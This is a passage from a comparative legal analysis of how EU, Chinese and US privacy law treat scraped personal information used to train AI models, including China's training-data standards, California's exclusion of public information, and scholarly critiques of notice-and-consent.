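Another difficulty, according to *论相对公开个人信息的合理使用* (2024), is that personal information is often "relatively public", meaning that people share it in a particular setting and expect it to stay there. For example, anyone can technically open a post in a small forum, but most of the forum's members would be surprised to find it in a chatbot's training data. The article cites a dispute over the video app Douyin as evidence, and proposes that a handler should have to show that the disclosure was lawful, that it notified people as required, and that its use stayed within limits. Scrapers would struggle to meet the notification requirement.

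### Sensitive information

Article 28 defines sensitive personal information as information that could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property if leaked or misused. This includes biometrics, religious beliefs, health, financial accounts and location tracking, as well as all information about children under 14. To process it, a handler must have a specific purpose and a real need, take strict protective measures, and get the person's separate consent or, for children under 14, a parent's or guardian's consent.

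The PIPL has no counterpart to the GDPR's exception for sensitive data that a person has manifestly made public. It also does not state whether Article 27, the exception for public information, takes priority over Article 29, which requires separate consent for sensitive information. If Article 29 takes priority, a developer needs separate consent for every public post in which people mention their own illnesses, and web-scale training becomes unlawful. On a looser reading, separate consent is a stricter form of consent, so a handler doesn't need it when one of the other conditions in Article 13 applies. Ning takes a position in between, arguing that the exception for public information never covers uses with a high risk of harm, which would include some uses of sensitive information but perhaps not all.

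The brother's diagnosis needs separate consent on any of these readings if, as Ning's account implies, his sister's post was not a lawful disclosure.

### The 2023 rules for generative AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August of that year. Article 7 requires developers to use data from lawful sources for both pre-training and fine-tuning. If the data includes personal information, they must obtain consent or fall under "other circumstances" that laws and administrative regulations prescribe.

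The phrase refers back to the PIPL. The measures contain no new exception, and as ministerial rules they could not create one. They also do not specify whether training falls within the reasonable scope of Article 27.

The agencies had published a draft in April 2023, which DigiChina translated as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Its consent clause was almost identical, but the provisions around it were stricter. The draft covered research and development, made providers responsible for the legality of their data sources, and required them to be able to ensure that the data was true, accurate, objective and diverse. The final text requires them only to take effective measures to improve these qualities. In the Chinese chapter of Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025), the law firm King & Wood Mallesons presents this as a deliberate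 easing of the burden. The agencies also dropped the draft's fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and rely mainly on penalties in existing laws.

The change of scope matters more for training, because the final measures do not apply to companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. They must still comply with the PIPL, but they don't have to show anyone their data. Once they launch a public service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general chatbots, Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. Article 19 lets regulators ask about the source, amount and types of training data.

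### How a developer checks a scraped corpus

Two national standards turn these duties into checks. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and China's standards body issued both in April 2025, and they took effect on 1 November 2025. SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), or GB/T 45652, covers data for pre-training and fine-tuning. SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), or GB/T 45654, covers generative AI services as a whole. Both are recommended standards, marked by the letters GB/T, so companies may in principle ignore them. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek were among the model developers that helped draft GB/T 45654.

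Under GB/T 45654, a developer that scrapes the web must record the address of each site it takes data from. It must not collect data that others have clearly barred, such as pages protected by robots.txt or another technical measure, or personal information whose subject has refused collection. The standard also requires a developer that uses a collection of links, such as CommonPool, to treat the linked content as data it collected itself.

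For personal information, both standards repeat the formula from the Interim Measures. The developer needs consent or another legal ground, and for sensitive information it needs separate consent or another legal ground. This wording leaves room for the looser reading of Article 29. (Readers who use the English version, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, will find "and" at this point, which would make consent compulsory in every case. The Chinese text has 或者, "or".)

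An appendix to GB/T 45654 describes how to test compliance. Assessors draw at least 1,000 items from the data the developer collected itself and check that each has a record of its time and source. They look for barred data in 100 of them. To test for personal information, they draw at least 4,000 items from the entire training set, and every item that contains it must have consent or another legal ground. They repeat the test for sensitive information. They also sample data the developer already knows contains personal information, taking at least 1,000 items or 10%. A single item without a legal ground means failure. By comparison, the test for illegal and harmful content allows up to 4% of a manually checked sample to fail.

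The Japanese audit by Minamoto and colleagues gives an idea of what assessors would find. If a Chinese corpus were similar, a sample of 4,000 texts would include about 1,600 with names, although some of those people would be dead or fictional. The sample would have about an 84% chance of including at least one text with a sensitive fact about an identifiable person. For each text, the assessors would have to work out who had published the information and whether the disclosure was lawful, which is rarely clear from a web page.

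GB/T 45652 is stricter than the law in places. Its main text accepts consent or another legal ground, but its test for pre-training data has assessors look for records of the person's authorisation and includes no alternative. Read literally, the test would fail a corpus that was lawful under Article 27. For fine-tuning data, even the main text requires authorisation for any personal information that remains after filtering. Other provisions are less strict. The standard recommends removing identifiers but does not require it. It requires developers to delete a person's information from their data on request, but does not mention models already trained on it.

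Although the standards are voluntary, regulators use them when a developer files a model for release. Duan (2026), one of the Han Kun lawyers who commented on the PIPL, explains in *China AI Note* that developers assess their training data against an earlier guideline, TC260-003, as part of the filing, and that GB/T 45654 refines its requirements. Chinese regulators, unlike their European counterparts, can therefore require a developer to account for its data before the public can use the model.

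### Does training fall within the "reasonable scope"?

Chinese scholars disagree on whether the law requires consent for training, and much depends on how closely a new use must match the purpose for which someone disclosed the information.

Zhang Xinbao (2024), a law professor at Renmin University, argues in *生成式人工智能训练语料的个人信息保护研究* for a loose interpretation of the law, because he thinks the law should encourage innovation. He would read the "purpose of disclosure" broadly enough to let developers train on public information. For information that isn't public, he would keep consent as the legal ground but relax the rules on purpose and notice. He wants regulators to lead enforcement, and he would let a developer defend itself against a claim for damages by showing that it had met the regulators' requirements.

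This defence would matter because, as Duan notes, Article 69 of the PIPL presumes that a handler is at fault when it infringes someone's rights in their personal information. If the standards count as regulatory requirements, a developer that passed their sampling tests could rebut the presumption even if the tests missed the plaintiff's information. Zhang accepts that technical barriers already put individuals at a disadvantage and limit their ability to exercise their rights, and his defence would add to that disadvantage.

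Li Mingxuan (2025), in *论大模型训练数据的合理使用*, makes a related argument about property rights in data. Li writes that developers obtain most training data by scraping public pages and collecting open datasets, and could not buy permission from so many rights holders. Allowing reasonable use would therefore, in Li's view, benefit society and would not usually harm the rights holders' market. The difficulty of getting permission also applies to personal information, since the people in a corpus are even harder to find than the owners of the websites. But the point about market harm doesn't address the harm to people whose illness appears in a chatbot's answer, who may suffer a good deal without losing any market.

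The case against is that training doesn't fit the legal test. *生成式AI对个人信息保护的挑战与风险规制* (2024), an article on the risks of generative AI, considers two tests of what is reasonable. The first is whether the new use matches the original purpose, and the second is whether it suits the context in which the person shared the information. The article concludes that generative AI can hardly pass either test. A general-purpose model has no single purpose to compare with the original one, and it takes the information out of its context. Ning's account supports the same conclusion for most posts, since she requires the purposes to be objectively consistent, though she does not rule out reuse for profit.

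Neither side has a decisive argument from the text. Zhang's reading explains why the legislature loosened the exception in the final draft. But if the purpose of posting on an open page is to let anyone use the information, the requirement of a reasonable scope restricts very little. The stricter reading makes that requirement a real limit, but it would also make almost every Chinese language model unlawful unless its developer somehow obtained consent. The "major influence" condition could offer a compromise, because training on one post among billions seldom affects its author, while a model that repeats an identifiable person's diagnosis could affect that person severely. But a developer would not know which posts its model will repeat until after training.

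For this reason, several scholars would rather change the rules than stretch them. The article on risks, for example, calls for new rules on how generative AI may use public information and for a different way of applying informed consent. *生成式人工智能个人信息利用的规范体系*, on rules for the use of personal information in generative AI, proposes different levels of consent for different kinds of data and a more relative standard of anonymisation. Under the PIPL, anonymised information is not personal information, so a relative standard could exempt a developer from the law, much as the EU Council's proposed article on pseudonymised data could.

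Wang Wanqing (2026), in *机器学习中已公开个人数据的合法利用路径*, also supports open use of public information but pays more attention to its consequences. She notes that the limits on scraping are unclear and that people can hardly exercise their rights. Where scraping would harm a platform's competitive interests, she wants developers to obtain the data through a licensed interface. She also wants them to disclose their training data after releasing a model so that people can intervene. This would be too late to keep anyone's data out of the first version, though it might help with the next.

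### Has a stricter text meant stricter practice?

There is little sign that regulators enforce consent for scraped data. China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, up 141.7% in a year, according to official figures quoted in an August 2026 opinion piece in Caixin Global. If regulators had applied the personal-information tests literally, few of the models these people use could have passed. Regulators may accept Article 27 as a sufficient legal ground for public pages, or assessors may not examine samples very closely. CSET's translators doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of GB/T 45654, because competition is fierce and Chinese companies release models quickly.

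Shi and Yang (2024), two employees of Shanghai's internet regulator, wrote in *大语言模型数据隐私保护的难点与探索* that large language models create new difficulties for informed consent and for the principle that companies should collect only what they need.

GB/T 45654 also suggests that privacy is not the regulators' main concern. The standard describes a library of at least 10,000 keywords for detecting unwanted content. The library must include at least 200 keywords for each of eight political and public-order risks, such as subversion, and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. The standard sets no such minimum for personal information. A developer preparing its filing has good reason to spend more effort on content with explicit quotas.

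Regulators seem to take consent more seriously where companies hold data that isn't public. The Chambers guide reports that they pay attention to companies that train algorithms on customers' personal information without authorisation. Duan lists poor management of training data among the targets of a national campaign against the misuse of AI, but names no developer that regulators punished for scraping personal information. Companies can ask their own customers for consent, and GB/T 45654 requires a record of authorisation before a provider trains on what users type.

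Changes in 2026 have mostly concerned particular groups of companies. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Barbara Li, 2026) describes simplified notice and consent rules that apply from 1 September to handlers with information on fewer than 100,000 people. A developer that pre-trains on the open web would pass that limit almost immediately, but a small firm that fine-tunes an existing model on its customers' records might stay below it. Caixin Global's piece mentions draft rules for large handlers, including encryption, access controls and the removal of identifiers, which protect information a company already has.

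The strictest proposal comes from the financial regulators, who are drafting AI guidelines for banks and insurers. Li reports that the drafts include a ban on using personal information as training data. Banks could ask their customers for consent more easily than almost any other business could, but under a ban that consent would make no difference.

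## What limits does United States law set, and how do the three systems compare?

United States law does not require a company to have a lawful basis before it uses personal information. A company may use the information unless a statute forbids it or the company has promised not to. As *A Survey of Web Content Control for Generative AI* (2024) notes, the country has no comprehensive federal data protection law, so the legality of training depends on the type of data and the state.

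The broadest federal rule bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) often enforces it against companies that break their own privacy promises, and has warned companies against quietly changing their terms to allow AI training. This enforcement does little for people whose information is scraped from web pages, because the scraper has made them no promises.

Twenty-two states have passed their own privacy laws, according to *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. California passed the first comprehensive one, and several of the largest model developers are headquartered there.

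### What California requires

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) dates from 2018, and voters strengthened it in 2020. It protects all residents of the state, whom it calls "consumers". It applies to for-profit companies that do business in California and meet one of three tests, such as having annual revenue above $25 million (adjusted for inflation). Large model developers easily meet the revenue test. Common Crawl, whose archive supplies much of their text, is a nonprofit, so the law probably doesn't apply to it.

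The *California Consumer Privacy Act*, reprinted by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, requires businesses to tell people, at or before collection, what information they collect, why, and whether they sell or share it. People can then ask a business to disclose, correct or delete their information, stop selling or sharing it, and limit its use of sensitive information. These rights take effect only when a person makes a request, and the business can use the information until then.

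These rules suit a company that collects information from its own customers, but they do much less when a developer copies the information from someone else's web page. The regulations of the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026), which enforces the law alongside the state's attorney general, exempt a business from giving notice if it does not collect information directly from the person and does not sell or share it. The GDPR would still require at least a public notice in that case. The right to deletion covers only information that the business collected from the person, so a scraper would not have to delete the carers' post. A business also doesn't have to offer the right to limit the use of sensitive information if it does not intend to infer characteristics about people from it, and a developer of a general language model can usually say that it doesn't.

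The right to stop a sale helps only if the developer sells the data, and most commercial developers keep their training sets and sell access to the model. But the statute now lists AI systems "capable of outputting personal information" among the formats that personal information can take. On a literal reading, a developer that licenses a model able to repeat someone's address is selling that person's information, though the statute does not settle whether this reading is correct.

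The right to know what a business holds is broader, because it covers information from any source. A group at UCLA Law tested this right by asking generative AI companies to disclose the personal information about them in training data. In 2024, the group told the privacy agency that the companies' replies were inadequate and asked it to clarify how the law protects information in training sets.

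### The limit on unexpected uses

Section 7002 of the agency's regulations also limits the purposes for which a business may use personal information. The purpose must match what the person would reasonably expect, or be compatible with the context in which the business collected the information. Any other purpose requires the person's consent.

The regulations list five things that shape expectations:

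- the relationship between the person and the business
- the type and amount of information
- its source and the way the business collected it
- how clearly the business explained the purpose
- how apparent the involvement of other companies is

One of the agency's examples resembles AI training. A cloud storage company uses a customer's files to research and develop an unrelated facial recognition service. The agency considers the link between the two purposes weak, which counts against finding them compatible.

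Suppose the owner of the carers' forum wanted to train a chatbot on members' private messages. The sister wrote hers to talk to other carers, so the link between her purpose and the training would be about as weak as in the cloud storage example. The owner could reply that the statute lists internal research for technological development as a business purpose, which counts in favour of compatibility. It could also point to its privacy notice, if that mentioned AI prominently when she joined. Without such a notice, it would probably need her consent, and her acceptance of general terms of use would not be enough. The statute defines consent almost as strictly as the GDPR does and excludes agreement obtained through manipulative design.

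This rule requires opt-in consent for unexpected uses, although the CCPA is usually described as an opt-out law. A 2022 legal commentary on LexBlog criticized the rule's first draft as confusing for this reason. The rule is California law's closest equivalent to the GDPR's purpose limitation.

Some training also requires a risk assessment, in which the business weighs the risks to people's privacy against the benefits. Morgan Lewis' *CCPA risk assessment requirements and best practices* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that a business needs one if it intends to use personal information to train facial or emotion recognition, or to train automated tools for significant decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. A business "intends" such a use even if it only permits others to make it. A developer whose customers may use its general-purpose model to screen job applicants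 could therefore need an assessment. The California Privacy Protection Agency removed references to artificial intelligence from these regulations to make them simpler to implement, but maintains that they can still apply to it.

### The exclusion of publicly available information

None of these rules applies to information that the statute regards as publicly available, because it does not count as personal information at all. The text of the definition appears in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2025), a proposal to narrow it. At present it covers:

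- information lawfully available from government records
- information that the business reasonably believes the person, or "widely distributed media", lawfully made available to the general public
- information made available by someone whom the person had told, if the person did not restrict it to a specific audience

The statute separately excludes truthful, lawfully obtained information on a matter of public concern. Biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge never counts as publicly available.

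The sister's details about herself clearly fall within the exclusion, since she posted them on an open page. A developer may copy them without giving notice, offering an opt-out or considering her expectations. The exclusion also covers sensitive information, including anything she wrote about her own health.

The last item on the list fits her brother almost exactly. He told her about his diagnosis and she made it available. Unless he had asked her to keep it within the family or some other specific audience, California law treats the diagnosis as public. That test depends on a conversation between the siblings that no developer could know about. The European test is whether he published the diagnosis himself, and he did not. Ning Yuan's reading of Chinese law leads to the same answer.

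Even if he had asked her to keep quiet, the developer could still argue that an open forum is a "widely distributed medium", a term the statute does not define. The developer would need only a reasonable basis for believing that the information was lawfully public, so an honest mistake might not put it in breach. The statute is more useful for information that never appeared on an open page, such as private messages, purchase histories and conversations with a chatbot.

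Free speech is one reason to exclude public data from privacy law. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that creating and spreading information counts as speech under the First Amendment. A law that stopped companies from collecting public facts would probably face a challenge on that ground. This makes it harder for the United States to adopt the GDPR's treatment of public data, though a narrower exclusion may still be possible.

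Senate Bill 435 would have narrowed the exception by deleting the clause about information that someone else passed on and by no longer allowing a business to rely on a reasonable but mistaken belief. Consumer Reports, in its *CR Support Letter for SB 435 Assembly Privacy* (2026), called the current exception ambiguous and out of line with what people reasonably expect. Mahoney (2026), in *Legislative Update and Authorization of Agency Positions on Pending Legislation*, presented the bill to the privacy agency's board as a way to strengthen privacy rights.

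The California Senate passed an earlier version of SB 435 by 39–0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 435 (Wahab)* (2026). That version would have protected sensitive information even when it was public. An Assembly committee held the amended bill on 13 August 2026, and the session ended that month. The legislature did pass a ban on selling or sharing sensitive information with third parties, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026).

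Most other state privacy laws follow the model Virginia adopted in 2021. They are stricter than California's on sensitive data, requiring a business to get a person's opt-in consent before using it. But like California's, they exclude publicly available information, often in nearly the same words. If the brother lived in Virginia, the maker of a symptom-tracking app would need his consent to train on the diagnosis he entered, but a company that copied the diagnosis from the forum would probably not need it.

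### Where United States law requires opt-in consent

Three kinds of information have opt-in rules of their own: children's data, biometrics and medical records.

Under the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998, websites and apps that target children under 13, or that know a user is under 13, need a parent's verifiable consent before they collect, use or disclose the child's personal information. They may not require a child to give more information than an activity reasonably needs. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) updated the regulations under the act and added biometric identifiers to the definition of personal information. The update took effect on 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it.

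Under the revised rule, parents must be able to agree to a service's own use of their child's information while refusing its disclosure to third parties, unless that disclosure is integral to the service. In its commentary on the rule, the FTC stated that disclosure to train or develop AI is not integral (quoted in Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA rule changes include AI training consent requirement*, 2025). The maker of a children's game therefore needs a parent's specific agreement before it gives recordings of children's voices to a model developer. Chinese law would require much the same through separate consent.

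The commentary guides FTC enforcement of the rule but does not bind courts as the rule does. It addresses disclosure to other companies. A game maker that trains its own model still needs parental consent, but parents do not get a separate choice about training.

COPPA also covers only information a service collects online from a child. Parents, schools and newspapers post a great deal about children, and COPPA does not stop scrapers from collecting it. The birth certificates that auditors found in CommonPool, and the photograph of an unconscious child captioned with the child's name, would most likely fall outside the rule, since small children rarely upload documents or photographs like these.

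Among United States laws, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 comes closest to a general consent rule that scraping could violate. It covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the retina, iris, hand or face. Before collecting any of these, a private company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain the person's written release. People can sue without waiting for a regulator and claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In 2024 the state limited each person to a single recovery, however often a company scanned them. Plaintiffs have used the Act to sue Clearview AI, which built a face-search engine from scraped photographs.

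The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act exempts photographs themselves, but federal courts in Illinois have allowed claims to proceed against companies that measured the faces in photographs. The developer of a face recognition model would therefore need written releases. The developer of an image generator probably would not, because the model learns from pictures without making a template of anyone's face.

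*Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024) shows how the Act treats someone in the brother's position. The plaintiff did not use Facebook, but his friends had uploaded photographs of him, and Facebook had computed a "face signature" from them to suggest whom to tag. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that the Act protects people who have no account with the company, but ruled for Meta because the signature could not identify a non-user. This reasoning helps developers because it requires that a biometric template be able to identify someone.

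The privacy rule issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health records held by healthcare providers, insurers, billing clearinghouses and the contractors who handle data for them. They need a patient's written authorisation for most uses beyond treatment, payment and running the organisation. A hospital would need the brother's signature to sell his records to a chatbot developer, but it might not need his signature to train a tool on them to improve its own care.

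A hospital also does not need authorisation if it removes identifiers. The simplest method is to remove 18 types of identifier, including names, contact details, exact dates and places smaller than a state. In the brother's case, the hospital would remove his name and town but could keep his age and diagnosis. It could then share the record for training without asking him.

HIPAA places duties on the organisation that holds the information. Neither the forum nor his sister is a healthcare provider, so HIPAA never applied to the post, even though the post contains the same diagnosis as his medical record.

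### The federal bills

Congress has debated a national privacy law for years without passing one. The main bill of 2026 is the Republican-backed SECURE Data Act, which would replace the 22 state privacy laws with a single standard. Its supporters told a House hearing in June that one set of rules would be simpler for small businesses. Democrats and privacy groups objected that it would weaken protections in states with stronger laws, such as California. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reported that consent was also in dispute.

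At the hearing, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, contrasted the bill with European regulation. "We're competing with China to innovate," he said. Competition with China is an odd reason for lighter rules on training data, because Chinese law on paper requires more of developers than any American state does.

A separate bipartisan draft on AI by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

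Neither has become law. In September 2026, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) reported that experts saw almost no chance of a privacy statute that year, given the midterm elections and other priorities in Congress. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

The executive branch has also tried to limit state rules, notably through President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has contested every federal attempt to pre-empt those laws since then. It argues that no president or agency can erase a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

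For training data, the dispute matters most because it affects what states may do next. State legislatures chose to exclude public information, and California came close to narrowing that exclusion. If Congress set a standard that states could not exceed, only Congress could narrow the exclusion.

### How firm is legitimate interest?

Outside the United States, regulators largely agree on the legal basis that developers should use. In the journal *International Data Privacy Law* (March 2026), Wenlong Li, Yueming Zhang, Qingqing Zheng and Aolan Li compared 19 guidelines that data protection authorities and similar bodies issued between 2020 and 2024, along with public enforcement actions against AI providers. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, summarises their findings in *GDPR's AI training legal battle* (2026).

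All 19 guidelines accept legitimate interest as a relevant basis for training, but they agree less on what it requires. Most authorities hold that people should be able to opt out and that the developer's interests should not override their choice. The authorities partly agree on the role of people's reasonable expectations, and they disagree most about how much data a developer may collect and whether it needs to scrape the web at all.

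Britain's Information Commissioner's Office first suggested that developers had no practical alternative to scraping and did not need to rigorously justify why it was necessary, but later told them to justify their approach. Only two authorities, France's CNIL and the regulator of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, listed specific purposes that would count as legitimate, such as detecting fraud.

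The study finds four positions on consent. The EDPB still gives consent an important role. The British office and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, doubt that it can work at scale. Singapore and the Southeast Asian association ASEAN present consent as the default but accept legitimate interest in practice. Australia insists on explicit consent for sensitive material such as photographs and recordings.

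Li and colleagues found that authorities rarely penalise companies for collecting too much data, have no benchmark for how much is too much, and often settle for minimal safeguards. They warn that legitimate interest could become "little more than a formality". In their earlier *Submission to the European Data Protection Board's Public Consultation*, the same four scholars wrote that many people see legitimate interest as a "free pass". They suggested routine audits, and possibly a ban on overly generic claims about the benefits of AI.

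The study is good evidence about regulators but weaker evidence about developers, because it compares guidance and enforcement and does not show whether companies carry out their internal balancing tests carefully. It covers guidelines only up to the end of 2024, before the EDPB drafted its far more detailed ones on scraping. European authorities dominate the sample, and PPC Land's account lists none from mainland China, whose law has no legitimate interests basis. India's doesn't either, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The agreement is therefore narrower than the phrase "global convergence" in the study's title suggests.

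The Cologne judgment on Meta's training partly supports the warning, because the developer of almost any large model could repeat the arguments about legitimate interest and necessity that succeeded there. If other courts follow Cologne, European and American rules for ordinary public posts will differ less in practice than their texts imply. The difference will mainly be that European law requires notices, an opt-out and a written assessment.

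### The three systems side by side

| | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Default rule** | A company needs one of six lawful bases | A company needs consent or one of six other grounds | A company may use the information unless a statute or its own promise forbids it |
| **Basis used for scraping** | Legitimate interest, with a balancing test | The exception for disclosed information | None needed |
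| **Public data** | The law protects it, but openness counts in the developer's favour | Usable within a "reasonable scope"; uses with a major influence on the person need consent | State privacy laws exclude it |
| **Sensitive data** | Forbidden without an exception, such as explicit consent or publication by the person | Separate consent, though scholars dispute whether this covers public information | California lets people limit some uses; most other state laws require opt-in; neither rule covers public information. Separate opt-in rules for children, biometrics and health records |
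| **Right to refuse** | Objection on grounds relating to the person's situation, which compelling reasons can override | Refusal without giving reasons | Opt-out of sale and sharing in California; no general right to refuse training |
| **Who enforces** | National supervisory authorities and courts | The internet regulator and other agencies, with checks before public release; courts | State attorneys general, California's privacy agency and the FTC; individuals under a few laws, such as Illinois's |

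More than one of the three systems can apply to the same company. The GDPR covers companies abroad that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) explains that the PIPL similarly covers companies that offer products to people in China or analyse their behaviour. Whether California's law applies depends on where the person lives. A developer with a worldwide chatbot may therefore have to comply with all three. The carers' post mentions a small town but may not make clear which country it is in.

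Suppose an outside developer scrapes the post from the open forum. In the EU, training on what the sister wrote about herself would probably pass the balancing test if the forum allowed scraping and the developer adopted safeguards. Her brother's diagnosis is sensitive data that he did not publish, so the developer would have to show that it had tried to keep such data out. Chinese scholars disagree about whether the sister's details fall within the reasonable scope, but according to Ning, using her brother's requires his separate consent. In California, the developer could use the whole post unless the brother had asked his sister to limit who knew about his diagnosis.

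The results change if only members can read the forum. The EDPB recommends leaving out pages behind a login, and the Chinese standard bars developers from collecting pages that a technical measure protects. California law would protect what the sister wrote about herself, since she shared it with a specific audience, but it might not protect what she wrote about her brother's illness. The clause about information that someone else passed on refers to the limits he set, not those she set, and read literally it does not require her to have told the general public.

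The brother's options also differ if he learns about the post and writes to the developer. Under the GDPR, he can object and ask the developer to delete his health data, and he can complain to a supervisory authority if it refuses. Under the PIPL, he can refuse further use without giving a reason. In California, if the exclusion applies, the CCPA does not require the developer to answer him. If it doesn't apply, he could ask what the developer holds about him and have mistakes corrected, but he could not make it delete the post, because the developer did not collect the information from him.

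## Why do scholars doubt that individual consent protects privacy?

European, Chinese and American law all rely partly on people to protect their own personal data. Depending on where they live, people may consent, object, opt out or ask for deletion. Legal scholars criticised this approach long before chatbots were trained on web data. They wrote mostly about shops, apps and social networks, and their criticism covers objections and opt-outs as well as consent.

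The best-known argument against relying on individual consent is Daniel Solove's *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2012), which the Harvard Law Review published in 2013. Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, describes "privacy self-management" as an approach that gives people notices, choices and rights and leaves them to weigh the costs and benefits. Under this approach, a person's consent makes almost any use of their data legitimate, whether the use is good or bad. Solove considers self-management a necessary part of privacy law but argues that people cannot do what it expects of them. Many other scholars now agree, and Lemley writes in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World* that privacy scholars are abandoning notice and consent "in droves".

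### Reading and weighing the terms

Few people read what companies tell them. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) cites a study which found that only one or two of every thousand people shopping for software online opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated how long it would take to read everything. The median privacy policy on 75 popular websites had 2,514 words. At 250 words a minute, that takes about ten minutes. From audience figures for March 2008, they estimated that an American internet user visited 59 sites a month at work and 112 at home. People return to many of the same sites each month, so multiplying by twelve would count those sites repeatedly. McDonald and Cranor therefore reduced the totals by factors of 0.66 and 0.74, based on how many sites people revisited from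 week to week:

59 × 12 × 0.66 + 112 × 12 × 0.74 ≈ 1,462 sites a year

At ten minutes each, that comes to about 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day. The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, which others still quote, but that figure does not match the paper's table.

The least certain part of McDonald and Cranor's estimate is the number of sites. The audience figures put the average user at 105 different sites a month overall, but McDonald and Cranor treated this as the number visited only at home. If 105 is the total, the estimate falls to about 930 sites and 155 hours a year. However, policies have grown longer. Those of the twenty most-used apps averaged 3,964 words in 2018, and reading McDonald and Cranor's 1,462 policies at that length would take 386 hours. Even 155 hours a year is more than anyone would spend reading policies, so the argument holds despite the uncertainty.

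Shorter notices have not helped much. In one experiment that Solove describes, simplifying privacy notices had essentially no effect on how well people understood them or how much information they were willing to disclose. A short notice also has to leave out most of what a person would need to know. Many people have false beliefs about privacy policies. In a Pew survey, 52% thought that a company with a privacy policy keeps all the information it collects confidential.

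Even people who understand a privacy notice have to weigh an immediate benefit, such as a discount, against a harm that may never happen. People tend to favour the short term and underestimate the chance that something will go wrong. Solove, who has studied privacy for more than 25 years, writes that he does not know enough to decide whether to use a smart doorbell.

### Too many companies, and harms that add up

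Better information would not solve what Solove calls the structural problems. Thousands of organisations hold data about each person, and nobody has time to manage their data with each one. Many harms also arise only when someone combines data from several sources. A username, a town and a pharmacy receipt may each reveal little, but together they can identify a person and an illness. Someone who agrees to disclose one of them cannot know what data others will later combine it with.

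The third structural problem is that each person decides alone, although the decisions affect society. Solove draws on other scholars who argue that privacy protects reading, discussion and the exploration of ideas. People who consider only their own interests will overlook these effects on society, even if they judge those interests perfectly.

Stricter consent rules can make the problem of scale worse. The GDPR requires separate consent for each purpose, so people see more requests and give less attention to each. The legal scholar Ella Corren treats this as a burden that firms pass on to individuals. She proposes that regulators consider this burden when they design rules, as they already consider the burden on firms.

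### The consent dilemma

If consent does not work, lawmakers could decide which uses of data to allow. Solove is wary of this because many uses have benefits as well as drawbacks, and people weigh them differently. Some gladly let a company track their location in return for a service. A ban would protect people who did not understand what they were agreeing to, but it would also override the choice of those who did. Solove calls this the consent dilemma. Consent is often not meaningful, but the obvious alternative, paternalism, denies people a choice even more directly.

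*Murky Consent* proposes that the law treat most privacy consent as "murky", somewhere between agreement and refusal, and give it less legal effect. A company with murky consent would have only a weak licence to use the data, and regulators could declare the consent invalid. The company would have to ask for consent properly, respect people's reasonable expectations, act loyally towards them and avoid unreasonable risk.

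This solves only part of the dilemma. Most of the protection would come from the duties, and a regulator or court would have to decide which risks are unreasonable, so much of the paternalism would return. But people could still refuse, which they could not do if the law simply permitted a use.

### When some people agree and others refuse

Self-management also assumes that a person's decision mainly affects that person, which Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) dispute in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*. If a few people disclose a trait, a company can learn which easily observed features go with it, then infer the trait in everyone else who has those features. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority" because the few who consent take the choice away from the rest.

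Scholars give the example of the American retailer Target, which wanted to know which customers were pregnant. It studied the purchases of customers who had signed up to its baby shower registry, found patterns that tended to signal a pregnancy, and looked for them among its other customers. A woman could stay off the registry and still receive a pregnancy score. Under the GDPR, that score would be personal data, and the company would need a lawful basis for it. But she could challenge the score only if she knew about it.

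Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, argues that companies collect data mainly to learn about people other than those who supply it. She distinguishes the vertical relation between a person and the company that collects their data from the horizontal relations between that person and everyone who shares some relevant feature. In her view, privacy law deals almost entirely with the vertical relation.

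She illustrates the difference with a company that makes software for recognising gang tattoos. Adam used to belong to a gang and regrets it. He uploads photographs of his tattoos to a site for enthusiasts and labels them as gang tattoos, hoping to help identify other members. The company buys the site and trains its software on the photographs. Ben has the same tattoo, and the police use the software to identify him as a gang member. Adam agreed freely and approves of the result, so nothing is wrong with his consent, and making it better informed or easier to withdraw would not protect Ben.

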